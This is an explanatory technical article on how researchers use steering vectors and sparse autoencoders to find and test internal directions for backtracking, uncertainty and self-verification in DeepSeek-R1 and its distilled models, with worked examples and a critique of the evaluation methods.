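# Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors for backtracking and self-verification in DeepSeek-R1 and other open reasoning models

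## Reasoning models, internal directions and what a steering test can show

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before its answer. The trace often includes expressions of doubt, rechecked steps and switches from one approach to another. Since 2025 researchers have tried to find out what corresponds to these behaviours inside the model, mainly with two tools. A steering vector is a list of numbers that they add to the model's internal activations while it writes, to make a behaviour more or less frequent. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, much simpler network that learns to break the activations up into parts from a large dictionary, and some of those parts seem to be active where a trace expresses doubt or changes course. Researchers can test a vector or a dictionary entry in the same way, by adding it to the activations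 or subtracting it. If it represents backtracking, adding it should make the model backtrack more, subtracting it should make the model backtrack less, and the rest of the trace should change as it would with more or less backtracking.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the models distilled from it

Many of these experiments use DeepSeek-R1 or smaller related models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with open weights, so anyone with enough hardware can read and change its activations. R1 needs a lot of hardware because it has 671 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only part of the network, so about 37 billion parameters are active for each token.

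In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first made a trial version of R1, called R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning alone to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learnt only to predict text. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. Simple rules rewarded a correct final answer and reasoning placed between the prescribed tags. Each response's score was its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training made high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned. Yet as its accuracy on AIME 2024 (an American mathematics competition) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its traces grew longer and contained more reflection and more attempts at alternatives. Guo and colleagues also saw a sudden rise in the word "wait", which they call an "aha moment", after a trace in which the model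 interrupts its own algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Reinforcement learning probably did not create all of this behaviour from scratch, since they note that V3-Base had already been exposed to a good deal of written reasoning from the web.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples in a conversational style, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. It then fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples, of which some 600,000 were reasoning traces that had ended in a correct answer and the rest covered writing, translation and similar tasks. A second stage of reinforcement learning completed the training. Some of R1's uses of "Hmm" and "Wait" may be a writing style it learned from the conversational examples.

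Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models, with 1.5, 7, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters (listed in the original abstract of *DeepSeek-R1*). DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning Qwen models (from Alibaba) and Llama models (from Meta) on traces written by R1. An 8-billion-parameter model takes far less compute to analyse than R1, and researchers often choose the distilled Llama of that size. But the distilled models learnt to backtrack by imitating R1's text. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) studies distilled models and leaves open whether its findings carry over to models that learnt to reason directly through reinforcement learning.

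DeepSeek has since released V3.2 and two V4 models, V4-Flash and V4-Pro, which The Indian Express covered in *DeepSeek unveils new, low-cost V4 AI models*. It announced V4.1-Flash in September (DeepSeek, 2026) and released an update to it in October (Global Times, *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*).

### Doubt, checking and backtracking

How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6? A reasoning model might write something like this invented trace:

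> (1) There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, so the answer is 25 + 16 = 41.
>
> (2) Hmm, I'm not sure I can simply add the two.
>
> (3) Up to 12, adding gives 3 + 2 = 5, but the numbers are 4, 6, 8 and 12, which is only four.
>
> (4) Adding counts some numbers twice, so I'll find the overlap and subtract it instead.
>
> (5) There are 8 multiples of 12, which gives 25 + 16 − 8 = 33.
>
> (6) Let me recount those: 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72, 84, 96. That's 8, so 33 is right.

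Sentence 2 expresses uncertainty without doing any work on the problem. Sentence 3 is self-verification, which means checking a step or answer already written, whether or not the check changes it. Sentence 4 is backtracking, which means abandoning the current line of reasoning, or reopening an answer already reached, to try something else. Sentence 6 is self-verification again, and this time the check doesn't change the answer.

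The behaviours often occur in sequence, as they do here, which makes them hard to separate statistically. But each can occur alone. A model can express doubt and carry on regardless, check a sum and confirm it, or switch to a shorter method without expressing doubt.

Words are a poor guide to which of these is happening. The trace above has only one cue word (a word such as "Wait" or "Hmm" that often accompanies doubt or backtracking), the "Hmm" in sentence 2, and the sentence that actually backtracks has none. R1's training data contain the opposite case. In one sample that Guo and colleagues print, a solution breaks off with "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps", goes back over the derivation and concludes that it was fine. Counting every "Wait" as backtracking would include this sample, although the model abandoned nothing.

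Researchers also define these behaviours differently. Venhoff and colleagues label sentences for uncertainty and for backtracking but have no label for self-verification. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2025) uses "reflection" for moments where the model revisits and re-evaluates earlier steps. That definition covers sentences 3 and 6, and arguably 4. Two experiments can therefore use different names for much the same behaviour, or the same name for different behaviours.

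### Directions in the residual stream

All these models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. In the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama this vector has 4,096 entries. If $x_\ell$ is the vector going into layer $\ell$, the vector coming out is

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F_\ell(x_\ell, \text{earlier positions}),$$

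where $F_\ell$ is whatever the layer computes, partly from the vectors at earlier tokens. After the last layer the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Since the layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, an experimenter can add something too, and the later layers will process the sum as they would any other activation. The effect can also outlast the token where it enters, both because later positions read from earlier ones and because the model goes on to read its own altered text.

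Steering requires choosing a vector to add to a model's activations. Galichin and colleagues cite a line of work, going back to word vectors in 2013, according to which language models represent concepts as directions in activation space. On this view, the further an activation lies along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present, whatever else the activation encodes. For example, Arditi and colleagues, whose work Venhoff and colleagues build on, traced a model's refusal of requests to a single direction.

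A direction in a model's activations may help predict that the model is about to backtrack, yet have no effect when added to those activations. Steering tests whether the direction can cause backtracking. But adding a vector shows only how the later layers respond to it. Testing whether the model relies on that direction when it backtracks without steering requires subtracting or removing it and checking whether the backtracking stops.

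The usual recipe for a steering vector is the difference of means. Collect activations where the behaviour occurs, $D_+$, and a comparison set, $D_-$, and subtract the averages:

$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{i \in D_+} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{j \in D_-} a_j.$$

Ideally, each example in $D_-$ would match one in $D_+$ in everything except the behaviour. Such pairs are rare in real traces, so Venhoff and colleagues use the whole dataset as $D_-$. This changes the length of $u$ more than its direction. If a share $p$ of the activations shows the behaviour, subtracting the overall mean gives $(1-p)$ times the vector obtained by subtracting the mean of the rest.

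A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose two backtracking sentences have activations (8, 5) and (10, 3), and two ordinary sentences have (2, 11) and (4, 13).

- The backtracking mean is (9, 4) and the mean of all four is (6, 8), so $u$ = (9, 4) − (6, 8) = (3, −4), a vector of length 5.
- To make vectors for different behaviours comparable, Venhoff and colleagues stretch or shrink each one to the length of the mean activation. Here that length is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so the scaled vector is $v$ = (6, −8).
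- Steering replaces an activation $x$ with $x + \alpha v$. With $\alpha$ = 1, the ordinary sentence at (2, 11) moves to (8, 3), in among the backtracking ones. With $\alpha$ = −1, the backtracking sentence at (8, 5) moves to (2, 13), in among the ordinary ones.

With $\alpha$ = 3, the ordinary sentence moves to (20, −13), far from anything the model produced by itself, so there is no reason to expect sensible text.

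The method can go wrong because a difference of means captures everything that differs on average between the two sets, and in R1's traces the wording differs along with the behaviour. Suppose the first coordinate in the example recorded a change of plan, and the second recorded only whether the sentence begins with "Wait". More of the length of the vector (3, −4) would then come from the word than from the change of plan.

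### Sparse autoencoders

A difference of means needs someone to label the behaviour first. An SAE starts without labels. It learns to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and somebody looks afterwards for the directions that matter. In the form that Galichin and colleagues use, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of strengths $f$, and a decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

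$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, so a strength is either zero or positive. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i} \rVert_2 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which grows as the copy gets worse. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds each active entry's strength times the length of its decoder column, scaled by $\lambda$. Without the column length, the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate. Together, the two terms favor a dictionary in which a few entries account for most of any given activation. The SAE of Galichin and colleagues has 65,536 entries for activations of 4,096 numbers, and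 on average 86 entries are active on a token.

A feature is one entry in the dictionary. It has a fixed direction, the column $W_{\text{dec},i}$, and a strength $f_i(x)$ that varies from token to token. A person or a language model gives the feature a label, such as "uncertainty feature", after reading the passages where it is most active. The label is a hypothesis about the feature, and steering is one way to test it.

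To steer with a single feature, Galichin and colleagues first record the highest strength it reaches on a sample of text, $f_i^{\max}$, and then add a multiple of its direction at every step:

$$x' = x + \gamma\, f_i^{\max}\, W_{\text{dec},i}.$$

If a feature had the direction (0.6, −0.8) and a highest strength of 5, then $\gamma$ = 2 would add (6, −8), the same vector as in the example above. Once a direction has been chosen, steering works the same way whether the direction came from an SAE feature or a difference of means, and the same tests apply to both. The formula changes $x$ itself rather than replacing it with $\hat{x}$, so whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in the stream.

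### Five tests for a steering claim

Suppose someone reports that a certain direction controls backtracking. The claim is that steering with it works as predicted, and five tests bear on that:

1. The behaviour rises when the experimenter adds the direction and falls when they subtract it.
2. The effect exceeds that of random or unrelated directions.
3. More changes than the cue words.
4. The text stays coherent.
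5. The length and accuracy of the reasoning move as the interpretation implies.

Passing test 1 alone is weak evidence that a direction controls backtracking, because directions that aren't specific to backtracking can also pass. For example, adding a direction that only makes the token "Wait" more likely produces more sentences that open with "Wait", and subtracting it produces fewer, so anyone who counts those sentences as backtracks will report control over backtracking. A direction that only delays the end of the trace also passes if the measure is the number of backtracks per trace, since a longer trace has room for more of them. A direction that damages the text can pass too. Steering one way might make the model loop on "Wait, wait, wait", and steering the other way might make it repeat a single step until the trace ends, without backtracking.

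Reasoning traces are long, so researchers usually have an LLM judge (a language model that labels sentences or grades outputs) count the behaviours in them. Venhoff and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o and acknowledge that it sometimes misses a behaviour or marks one that is not there. When the same judge labels the sentences used to build the vector and then scores the steered traces, its mistakes can affect both steps. For example, a judge that labels every "Wait" as backtracking will help build a vector that makes the model write "Wait" more often, and will then count each extra "Wait" as backtracking.

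Test 2 requires a control, which should at least have the same length as the steering vector and be added at the same layer. A random direction is a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 1/64, so a random vector hardly moves the activation along any direction that the later layers use. A steering vector that has a larger effect than a random one does something, but not necessarily something specific to backtracking. A vector made by the same method for an unrelated behaviour, such as recalling facts, is a stricter control. So is one made from the same sentences with the labels shuffled, since that keeps everything about the method except the behaviour.

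Test 3 requires checking whether the model, after writing "Wait", tries another method or repeats the same calculation. It also requires checking whether steering makes changes of approach without a cue word, like sentence 4 of the trace above, more frequent. An experimenter can also block the cue words and see whether the steering still works. However, the word itself can bring about the behaviour. A model trained on R1's traces has seen "Wait" followed by reconsideration many times, so a direction that only promotes the word may well cause some real reconsideration. To distinguish such a direction from one for backtracking itself, an experimenter can insert "Wait" into an unsteered trace at the same places and compare the results.

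Whether the model's output stays coherent depends largely on the steering strength. Galichin and colleagues tried values of $\gamma$ from 1 to 8 with ten features on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They found that values from 1 to 3 affected the output without much damage to the model's abilities, and used 2 from then on. An effect that appears only at strengths where the text has begun to break down is weak evidence about how the model normally reasons.

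Test 5 is the most demanding because the experimenter must say in advance what the direction is supposed to do. A higher score or a longer trace is not enough. Galichin and colleagues steered with feature 61104, which they interpret as uncertainty, and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 66.7% (four more problems out of thirty). But the average trace became slightly shorter, falling from 12,400 tokens to 12,000, which does not fit the simple explanation that more doubt leads to more checking and therefore to better answers. More backtracking should lengthen traces. It should help on problems where the model's first attempt was wrong, and it may hurt where the first attempt was right and the model now abandons it. An average over all problems can hide both effects. Subtracting a self-verification direction gives the most specific prediction: the trace should get shorter, and the new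 errors should appear on problems where the unsteered model had made a mistake and caught it.

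## Steering vectors for backtracking and uncertainty in the distilled R1 models

Venhoff and colleagues built steering vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and two other behaviours in three distilled R1 models. They had GPT-4o label the sentences in 500 traces, averaged the activations for each label, and added or subtracted the resulting vectors while the models worked on 50 new tasks. Adding the backtracking vector raised the share of backtracking sentences and subtracting it lowered the share. The uncertainty vector had the same effect on expressions of uncertainty, so both vectors pass test 1. The experiment shows much less about the other four tests, partly because of how the researchers made the vectors and what they measured.

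### Six labels for the sentences of a trace

The researchers chose six categories of behaviour after reading 100 traces by R1 and 100 answers by GPT-4o. GPT-4o then split each trace into segments and gave each segment one label, so a sentence that showed two behaviours became two segments.

| Label | What GPT-4o looks for | Distilled models | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initializing | restating the task, first thoughts | 7% | 9% |
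| Deduction | a conclusion from the current approach | 52% | 57% |
| Adding knowledge | recalled facts | 15% | 24% |
| Example testing | examples that test the current approach | 6% | 5% |
| Uncertainty estimation | a statement of the model's own uncertainty | 9% | 2% |
| Backtracking | a decision to change approach | 4% | 1% |

The percentages are average shares of sentences on 100 tasks, for five distilled models and five Qwen and Llama models without reasoning training. The distilled models also wrote more, averaging 27.6 sentences per response against 14.4 for the others. Multiplying the average shares by the average lengths gives roughly 1.1 backtracking sentences and 2.5 uncertain ones per response in the distilled models, against about 0.1 and 0.3 in the others. The two groups differ clearly, but backtracking is rare even in the distilled models.

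Example testing is the closest label to self-verification. In the previous section's invented trace, it would cover the check on the numbers up to 12 but not the recount at the end. Example testing hardly differs between the two groups of models.

Uncertainty and backtracking are also hard to tell apart. In one trace from Venhoff and colleagues, a model starts to divide 52 by 6, gets 8.666, and continues, "but maybe I should compute it step by step". GPT-4o labelled this as uncertainty, but the model is dropping one method of calculation for another, which fits the definition of backtracking at least as well. Some of the same authors later replaced these hand-written categories with ones learnt from a dictionary trained on whole sentences.

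### From labelled segments to vectors

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 500 tasks, which fall into ten categories: mathematical logic, spatial reasoning, verbal logic, pattern recognition, lateral thinking, causal reasoning, probabilistic thinking, systems thinking, creative problem solving and scientific reasoning. The models were the distilled Llama-8B, Qwen-1.5B and Qwen-14B, although the caption of the paper's opening figure refers to DeepSeek-R1's backtracking vector. Each model always chose the most likely next token and generated at most 1,000 tokens per response. In an earlier version, from March 2025, Venhoff and colleagues used 300 tasks and two distilled models.

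For each labelled segment the researchers took the residual stream at the token just before the segment and over the segment itself, up to ten tokens. They included the earlier token to capture the point at which the model turns to the behaviour. Let $S_i$ be all the positions collected for one behaviour in trace $i$, and $a_\ell(t)$ the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The researchers averaged within each trace first and then across the traces that contain the behaviour:

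$$u_\ell = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{i \in D_+}\left(\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{t \in S_i} a_\ell(t)\right) - \bar{a}_\ell .$$

Here $\bar{a}_\ell$ is the average over the full dataset. A trace that backtracks once counts as much as one that backtracks ten times, so a few traces that backtrack often don't dominate the vector. The researchers then scaled $u_\ell$ to the length of the mean activation, as in the previous section's worked example.

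The token window gives cue words a lot of weight. For example, one sentence that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking begins "Wait, perhaps it refers to something". A ten-token window on that sentence includes "Wait" and the comma but little of the new approach that follows. If many backtracking sentences open like this, part of the vector will represent the opening words.

Sampling noise is probably a smaller problem. At about one backtracking sentence per trace, 500 traces should include a few hundred that backtrack at least once. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors from 150 matched pairs of examples had a cosine above 0.95 with a vector from 500 pairs on most of the datasets. The smaller samples were drawn from the same 500 pairs, which raises the cosine somewhat, and matched pairs are cleaner data than labelled traces. Even so, a few hundred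 traces are probably enough for a stable average, though more traces would not remove a mistake that the judge makes consistently.

### Choosing the layer by attribution patching

The recipe yields a candidate vector at every layer, and the researchers had to choose one layer for each behaviour. The direct way to compare layers is activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on some text, replaces one activation with another, and records the change in a measure $L$ of the output. This needs a separate run for every layer and position. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate from the gradient of $L$, which a single backward pass supplies for all of them at once:

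$$\Delta L \approx (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a_{\text{clean}}} .$$

Venhoff and colleagues set the patched activation to $a_{\text{clean}} + u_\ell$ at the position just before a labelled segment, so the estimated effect reduces to $u_\ell^{\top}\,\partial L/\partial a$. For the earlier example vector (6, −8), a gradient of (0.3, −0.1) at one layer gives an estimated effect of 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. A gradient of (0.4, 0.3) at another layer gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the vector should make no difference there, whatever its length.

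For $L$ they used the KL divergence of the next-token prediction, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. They took the absolute value of each estimate and averaged over all the labelled segments. The scores peaked in the middle layers. Llama-8B also had high scores in its first layers, but they excluded those layers because the vectors there resembled the embeddings of particular tokens (the vectors that represent words on input). They chose layer 12 for all four behaviours in Llama-8B. In Qwen-1.5B they chose layer 17 for backtracking and layer 18 for uncertainty. In Qwen-14B they chose layer 29 for both and layer 24 for adding knowledge.

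A high score means that the vector changes the next-token prediction a lot, but not necessarily towards backtracking, because the KL divergence registers any change and the absolute value discards the sign. The estimate is also a linear approximation, which is least reliable for large changes such as adding a vector as long as the mean activation. The paper also doesn't define the distribution against which it measures the divergence. It can't be the model's own unpatched prediction, since the divergence has its minimum there and the gradient would be zero. Attribution patching is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist layers, but the evidence about backtracking has to come from the steering experiments.

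### Steering 50 new tasks

The researchers steered with each vector in both directions on 50 tasks that they had not used to build it. They left out initializing and deduction, which aren't specific to reasoning models. In all three models the share of each remaining behaviour moved in the expected direction. (The conclusion of the paper describes the steering as effective across 500 tasks, but 500 is the number of tasks behind the vectors.)

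Venhoff and colleagues plot the shares as bars without giving their values, so the paper is better evidence of whether steering raises or lowers the shares than of how much. At the average rate above, 50 unsteered traces contain only about 55 backtracking sentences. Subtracting the vector can therefore remove at most about one sentence per trace on average, while adding it could increase the count by much more.

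Unlike a count per trace, the share of sentences does not necessarily rise when a trace gets longer. But a share can hide a change, as the paper's one full example of steering shows. In it, the researchers steer Qwen-14B with the adding-knowledge vector on the task of finding the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards.

- Without steering, 5 of the 21 labelled segments add knowledge (24%). The trace works out that there are 22,100 possible hands and breaks off there.
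- With the vector added, 8 of 13 segments add knowledge (62%). The model recites facts about suits, combinations and the hypergeometric distribution, and breaks off in the middle of a formula.
- With the vector subtracted, 2 of 8 segments add knowledge (25%). The model describes the calculation in textbook style and never works out a number.

Subtracting the vector cut the recalled facts from five to two, but their share stayed the same because the whole trace shrank. The expressions of uncertainty in the unsteered trace also disappeared, and the model wrote that the deck has 27 cards that are not hearts, when it has 39. That error would change the probability from 13.8% to 9.5%. A single example can't show how common such errors are, but it does show that a label's share doesn't capture all the effects of steering. All three texts are readable, which is mildly encouraging for test 4, though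 the paper reports no measure of coherence and no comparison of steering strengths.

### How far backtracking and uncertainty overlap

Test 2 asks whether the effect belongs to this direction in particular. Venhoff and colleagues report no steering with random vectors. They do report the cosines between their own vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones:

| Pair of vectors | Llama-8B | Qwen-14B |
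|---|---|---|
| Backtracking and uncertainty | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Backtracking and deduction | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Uncertainty and deduction | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Backtracking and adding knowledge | 0.23 | 0.36 |

Since the researchers scaled the vectors to equal length, adding the backtracking vector in Llama-8B moves the activation 68% as far along the uncertainty direction as adding the uncertainty vector does. They call this overlap moderate and attribute it to models often expressing uncertainty before they change course. They cite the steering results to argue that the two behaviours are fundamentally different mechanisms, but those results show only how each vector affects its target behaviour. To separate the two, they would have to report whether the backtracking vector increases backtracking more than it increases uncertainty, and whether the uncertainty vector increases uncertainty more than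 backtracking.

The overlap with deduction is harder to explain, because deduction is what a model does when it isn't changing course. The comparison set may be responsible. Suppose the six labels covered every token, and the overall mean $m$ were the average of the six category means $m_c$, each weighted by its share $p_c$. The vectors $u_c = m_c - m$ would then cancel out:

$$\sum_c p_c\,u_c = \sum_c p_c\,m_c - m = 0 .$$

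In that case every vector would have a negative cosine with at least one other. But the published cosines, which cover five of the six categories, are positive for all ten pairs in both models. The missing category, example testing, is probably too rare to balance the rest. More likely, the overall mean includes many tokens that no category mean covers, because it is taken over whole traces and the category means are taken over the opening tokens of segments. All the vectors would then share a component that separates the opening of a sentence from its middle, and steering with any of them would add that component too.

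A component shared by two vectors can produce a large cosine by itself. If it accounts for half of each vector's squared length and the vectors are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is 0.5. The cosine between backtracking and uncertainty is higher than the cosine between backtracking and deduction by only 0.12 in Llama-8B and 0.08 in Qwen-14B, so much of the overlap between backtracking and uncertainty may have little to do with doubt. Subtracting the mean over the opening tokens of deduction segments, instead of the overall mean, could remove most of the shared component.

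The experiment does not pass test 2 because it lacks a control. Steering with the adding-knowledge vector and measuring the share of backtracking sentences would have taken little extra work. In Llama-8B, this vector has the same length as the backtracking vector and is added at the same layer, so if it had left that share unchanged, that would have been good evidence that the backtracking vector is specific.

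### One judge for the labels and the scores

GPT-4o labelled the sentences that define the vectors and then scored the steered traces. It received only the text of each trace, without being told whether or how the researchers had steered it, so it couldn't directly favour the expected result. Its consistent mistakes could still affect both steps.

GPT-4o labeled 1% of the comparison models' sentences as backtracking. Even if all of those labels were wrong, the same error rate would explain only about a quarter of the 4% it found in the distilled models. But the error rate could be higher in the distilled models' text, which probably contains far more cue words. The mistakes that matter most here are on sentences that begin with "Wait" and then continue the same line of reasoning, and there is no estimate of how often GPT-4o mislabels these as backtracking.

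A more basic problem may be that GPT-4o rewrote the text while labelling it, which would leave some labels with no exact tokens to attach to. In the paper's annotated example, GPT-4o's labelled text contains sentences that are not in the trace printed above it, including one about a dry riverbed. A note left in the paper's June 2025 version acknowledges the mismatch. The researchers may only have paired up two different traces.

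Venhoff and colleagues suggest using several models or human validation to improve the labels. A second judge would help most if it scored the steered traces but had not labelled the data used to compute the vectors. An experimenter could also test how much the labels depend on wording by deleting the cue words from the steered traces and having the judge label them again. If the extra backtracking disappeared, the vector would mostly have changed the wording.

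Without such a check, test 3 remains unresolved, even though the vectors have low similarity to token embeddings at the chosen layers. Later layers can still turn a vector that resembles no particular word into a higher probability for "Wait". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) compares several baselines on a reasoning model and reports that token-level attributes do not explain its backtracking vectors, but it takes its main vector from the base model and measures the effect by counting "Wait". Counting avoids the judge's errors but measures only the cue word.

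### Accuracy and length

The paper reports no task accuracy, so test 5 remains open too. The 1,000-token cap makes the test harder to apply, because a trace that reaches the cap can't grow any longer and may never state an answer. *VERS* (2026), a later work on steering reasoning models, reports an unsteered run that averaged 3,850 tokens and 28.7 paragraphs of doubt per output, with 54.2% of answers correct and 0.75% of outputs at the token limit. The models and tasks differ, but a 1,000-token cap would cut off most of a trace that long, including many of the places where a model reconsiders an answer. The experiment on the distilled models lacks a comparison of such figures with and without steering.

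Later experiments with other steering directions do measure accuracy. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering* steers distilled R1 models to stop them from reasoning longer than a problem needs. It attributes the limited effect of a plain steering direction to noise, and removes the noise by projecting the direction onto a low-dimensional region that the activations occupy. Output shrank by up to 71%, and accuracy held steady or improved on several mathematics benchmarks. This suggests that at least some of what these models write is unnecessary, but it does not show which behaviour the steering removed.

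*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closer to test 5, because it counts separately how often a steered model recovers from a wrong answer and how often it abandons a right one. Suppressing backtracking made recoveries somewhat rarer, but the net change in accuracy was close to zero. If the vectors of Venhoff and colleagues work the same way, they would have needed these two counts, not just average accuracy, to see an effect.

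## A backtracking direction taken from the base model

Venhoff and colleagues took their steering vectors from models that had already learnt to backtrack, so their results can't show whether the direction existed before that training. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues looked for it in Llama-3.1-8B, the base model that DeepSeek fine-tuned to make its 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama. They computed a vector entirely from the base model's activations. Adding it makes the distilled model backtrack about as much as adding a vector from the distilled model itself. Neither vector makes the base model backtrack. They conclude that reasoning training repurposed a representation the base model already had.

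### Earlier tokens and a different model

The experiment uses much the same method as the previous one, and two of its four researchers, Constantin Venhoff and Neel Nanda, worked on both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 300 prompts in ten categories, the distilled Llama answered them, and GPT-4o marked the sentences that backtrack. The researchers changed which tokens they averaged over and which model the activations came from.

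Venhoff and colleagues had averaged over the opening of each backtracking sentence, which often includes the word "Wait". Ward and colleagues tried earlier windows, with various offsets and steering strengths, at layer 10 of the distilled model. The best window lay between 13 and 8 tokens before the backtracking sentence, usually covering the start of the previous sentence, and it worked better than a window with no offset. In the first section's invented trace, the model backtracks in sentence 4, so the window would fall on the list "4, 6, 8 and 12" in sentence 3, where no word signals a change of method.

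The offset keeps the opening "Wait" of the backtracking sentence out of the average, but other cue words may remain, because sentences expressing doubt often follow one another and the previous sentence may also begin with "Wait". The researchers also chose the offset based on how many cue words the resulting vector produced, which favours vectors that produce many of them.

The paper takes the early window as a sign that the direction helps cause the decision to backtrack. Timing alone can't establish causation, and the steering results are better evidence.

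For the second change, the researchers ran the distilled model's traces through the base model, so the base model didn't have to write any. They recorded its activations at the same positions, with the same labels. They then took the difference of means for each model, using a comparison set drawn from all the traces. Adding a vector from one model to the other's activations makes sense because the two have the same architecture and the distilled model started as a copy of the base model.

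The paper gives a fixed offset before the ends of sentences as an example of the positions to use. If the researchers used the same offset for both averages, the vector should contain less of the component that distinguishes the start of a sentence from its middle. That component probably inflated the cosine similarities that Venhoff and colleagues reported.

### Two vectors and two models

To measure backtracking, the researchers counted cue words. Their metric is the fraction of words in a trace that are "wait" or "hmm":

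$$b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{w\,\in\,\text{trace}} \mathbb{1}\big[w \in \{\text{wait}, \text{hmm}\}\big].$$

A 400-word trace with three of these words scores 0.75%. With two vectors and two models to steer, there are four combinations:

| Source of the vector | Steering the distilled model | Steering the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | cue words rise | no backtracking |
| Distilled model | cue words rise about as much | no backtracking |

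The researchers repeated the procedure at all 32 layers, and both kinds of vector were most effective around layer 10. This is close to layer 12, which Venhoff and colleagues had chosen for the same model using attribution patching. The paper describes only the effect of adding the vector, so the subtraction half of test 1 is unresolved.

At layer 10, the base-derived and distilled-derived vectors have a cosine of about 0.74, which means that about 55% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Ward and colleagues call the vectors "nearly identical" in their summary on the forum LessWrong, which is too strong. In Qwen-14B, the vectors for backtracking and uncertainty had a cosine of 0.78, and Venhoff and colleagues treated those as two different behaviours. Still, two random vectors with this many dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so the base model and the distilled model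 clearly have something in common here. Computing the same cosine for another behaviour, such as deduction, would show how much of the 0.74 comes from one model being a fine-tuned copy of the other.

Gradients could explain the table simply. In the earlier example of attribution patching, the vector (6, −8) had no effect with one gradient and an effect of 2.6 with another. Suppose the first is the gradient of the score for "Wait" at layer 10 of the base model, and fine-tuning changes it into the second. The same vector would then leave that score unchanged in the base model and raise it in the distilled one. On this account, the base model already had the direction, and fine-tuning changed how the later layers respond to it.

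The base model's failure to backtrack may depend on the text it is continuing and on which words the metric counts. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without reasoning training. On its own, the model reflected on its work in 0.6% of cases on MATH-500. In one of these, it wrote "Reconsider" where a distilled model would probably have written "Wait", and the metric above would miss this. When given a distilled model's reasoning up to just before a "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases. They also report that a difference-of-means vector can raise and lower reflection in both the pretrained and distilled models. Qwen2.5 is a different model family, so these findings don't contradict the Llama result, but they suggest a stricter test in which the base Llama is steered partway through a trace that the distilled model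 wrote.

### Counting "wait" and "hmm"

The metric counts two words, so extra "waits" may not come with extra backtracking. An appendix to *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* compares a keyword check, which flags any sentence containing "wait", with GPT-4o's labels at four steering strengths. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that GPT-4o also labelled as backtracking. Recall is the share of GPT-4o's backtracking sentences that the keyword check flagged. The last column divides recall by precision, which gives the number of flagged sentences relative to the number GPT-4o found.

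| Steering strength | Precision | Recall | Flagged sentences relative to GPT-4o's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 65% | 1.02 |
| 4 | 63% | 67% | 1.07 |
| 8 | 48% | 68% | 1.41 |
| 12 | 48% | 63% | 1.32 |

Without steering, the keyword check finds about as many backtracking sentences as GPT-4o does, though often not the same ones. At steering strengths 8 and 12, it counts 30 to 40% more than GPT-4o does. So strong steering produces many "waits" that GPT-4o doesn't label as backtracking, but not enough to explain a large rise in the count. At every strength, about a third of the sentences that GPT-4o labels as backtracking contain no "wait".

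The researchers also judged sentences themselves, and agreed that about 83% of those the keyword check flagged were backtracking. Some of GPT-4o's disagreements arose because it labelled backtracking as uncertainty. The earlier experiment lacked a human check like this one, though the judges here were the people who had proposed the hypothesis. Together, these comparisons are moderately good evidence on test 3, since they indicate that the steered model usually reconsiders something after writing "wait".

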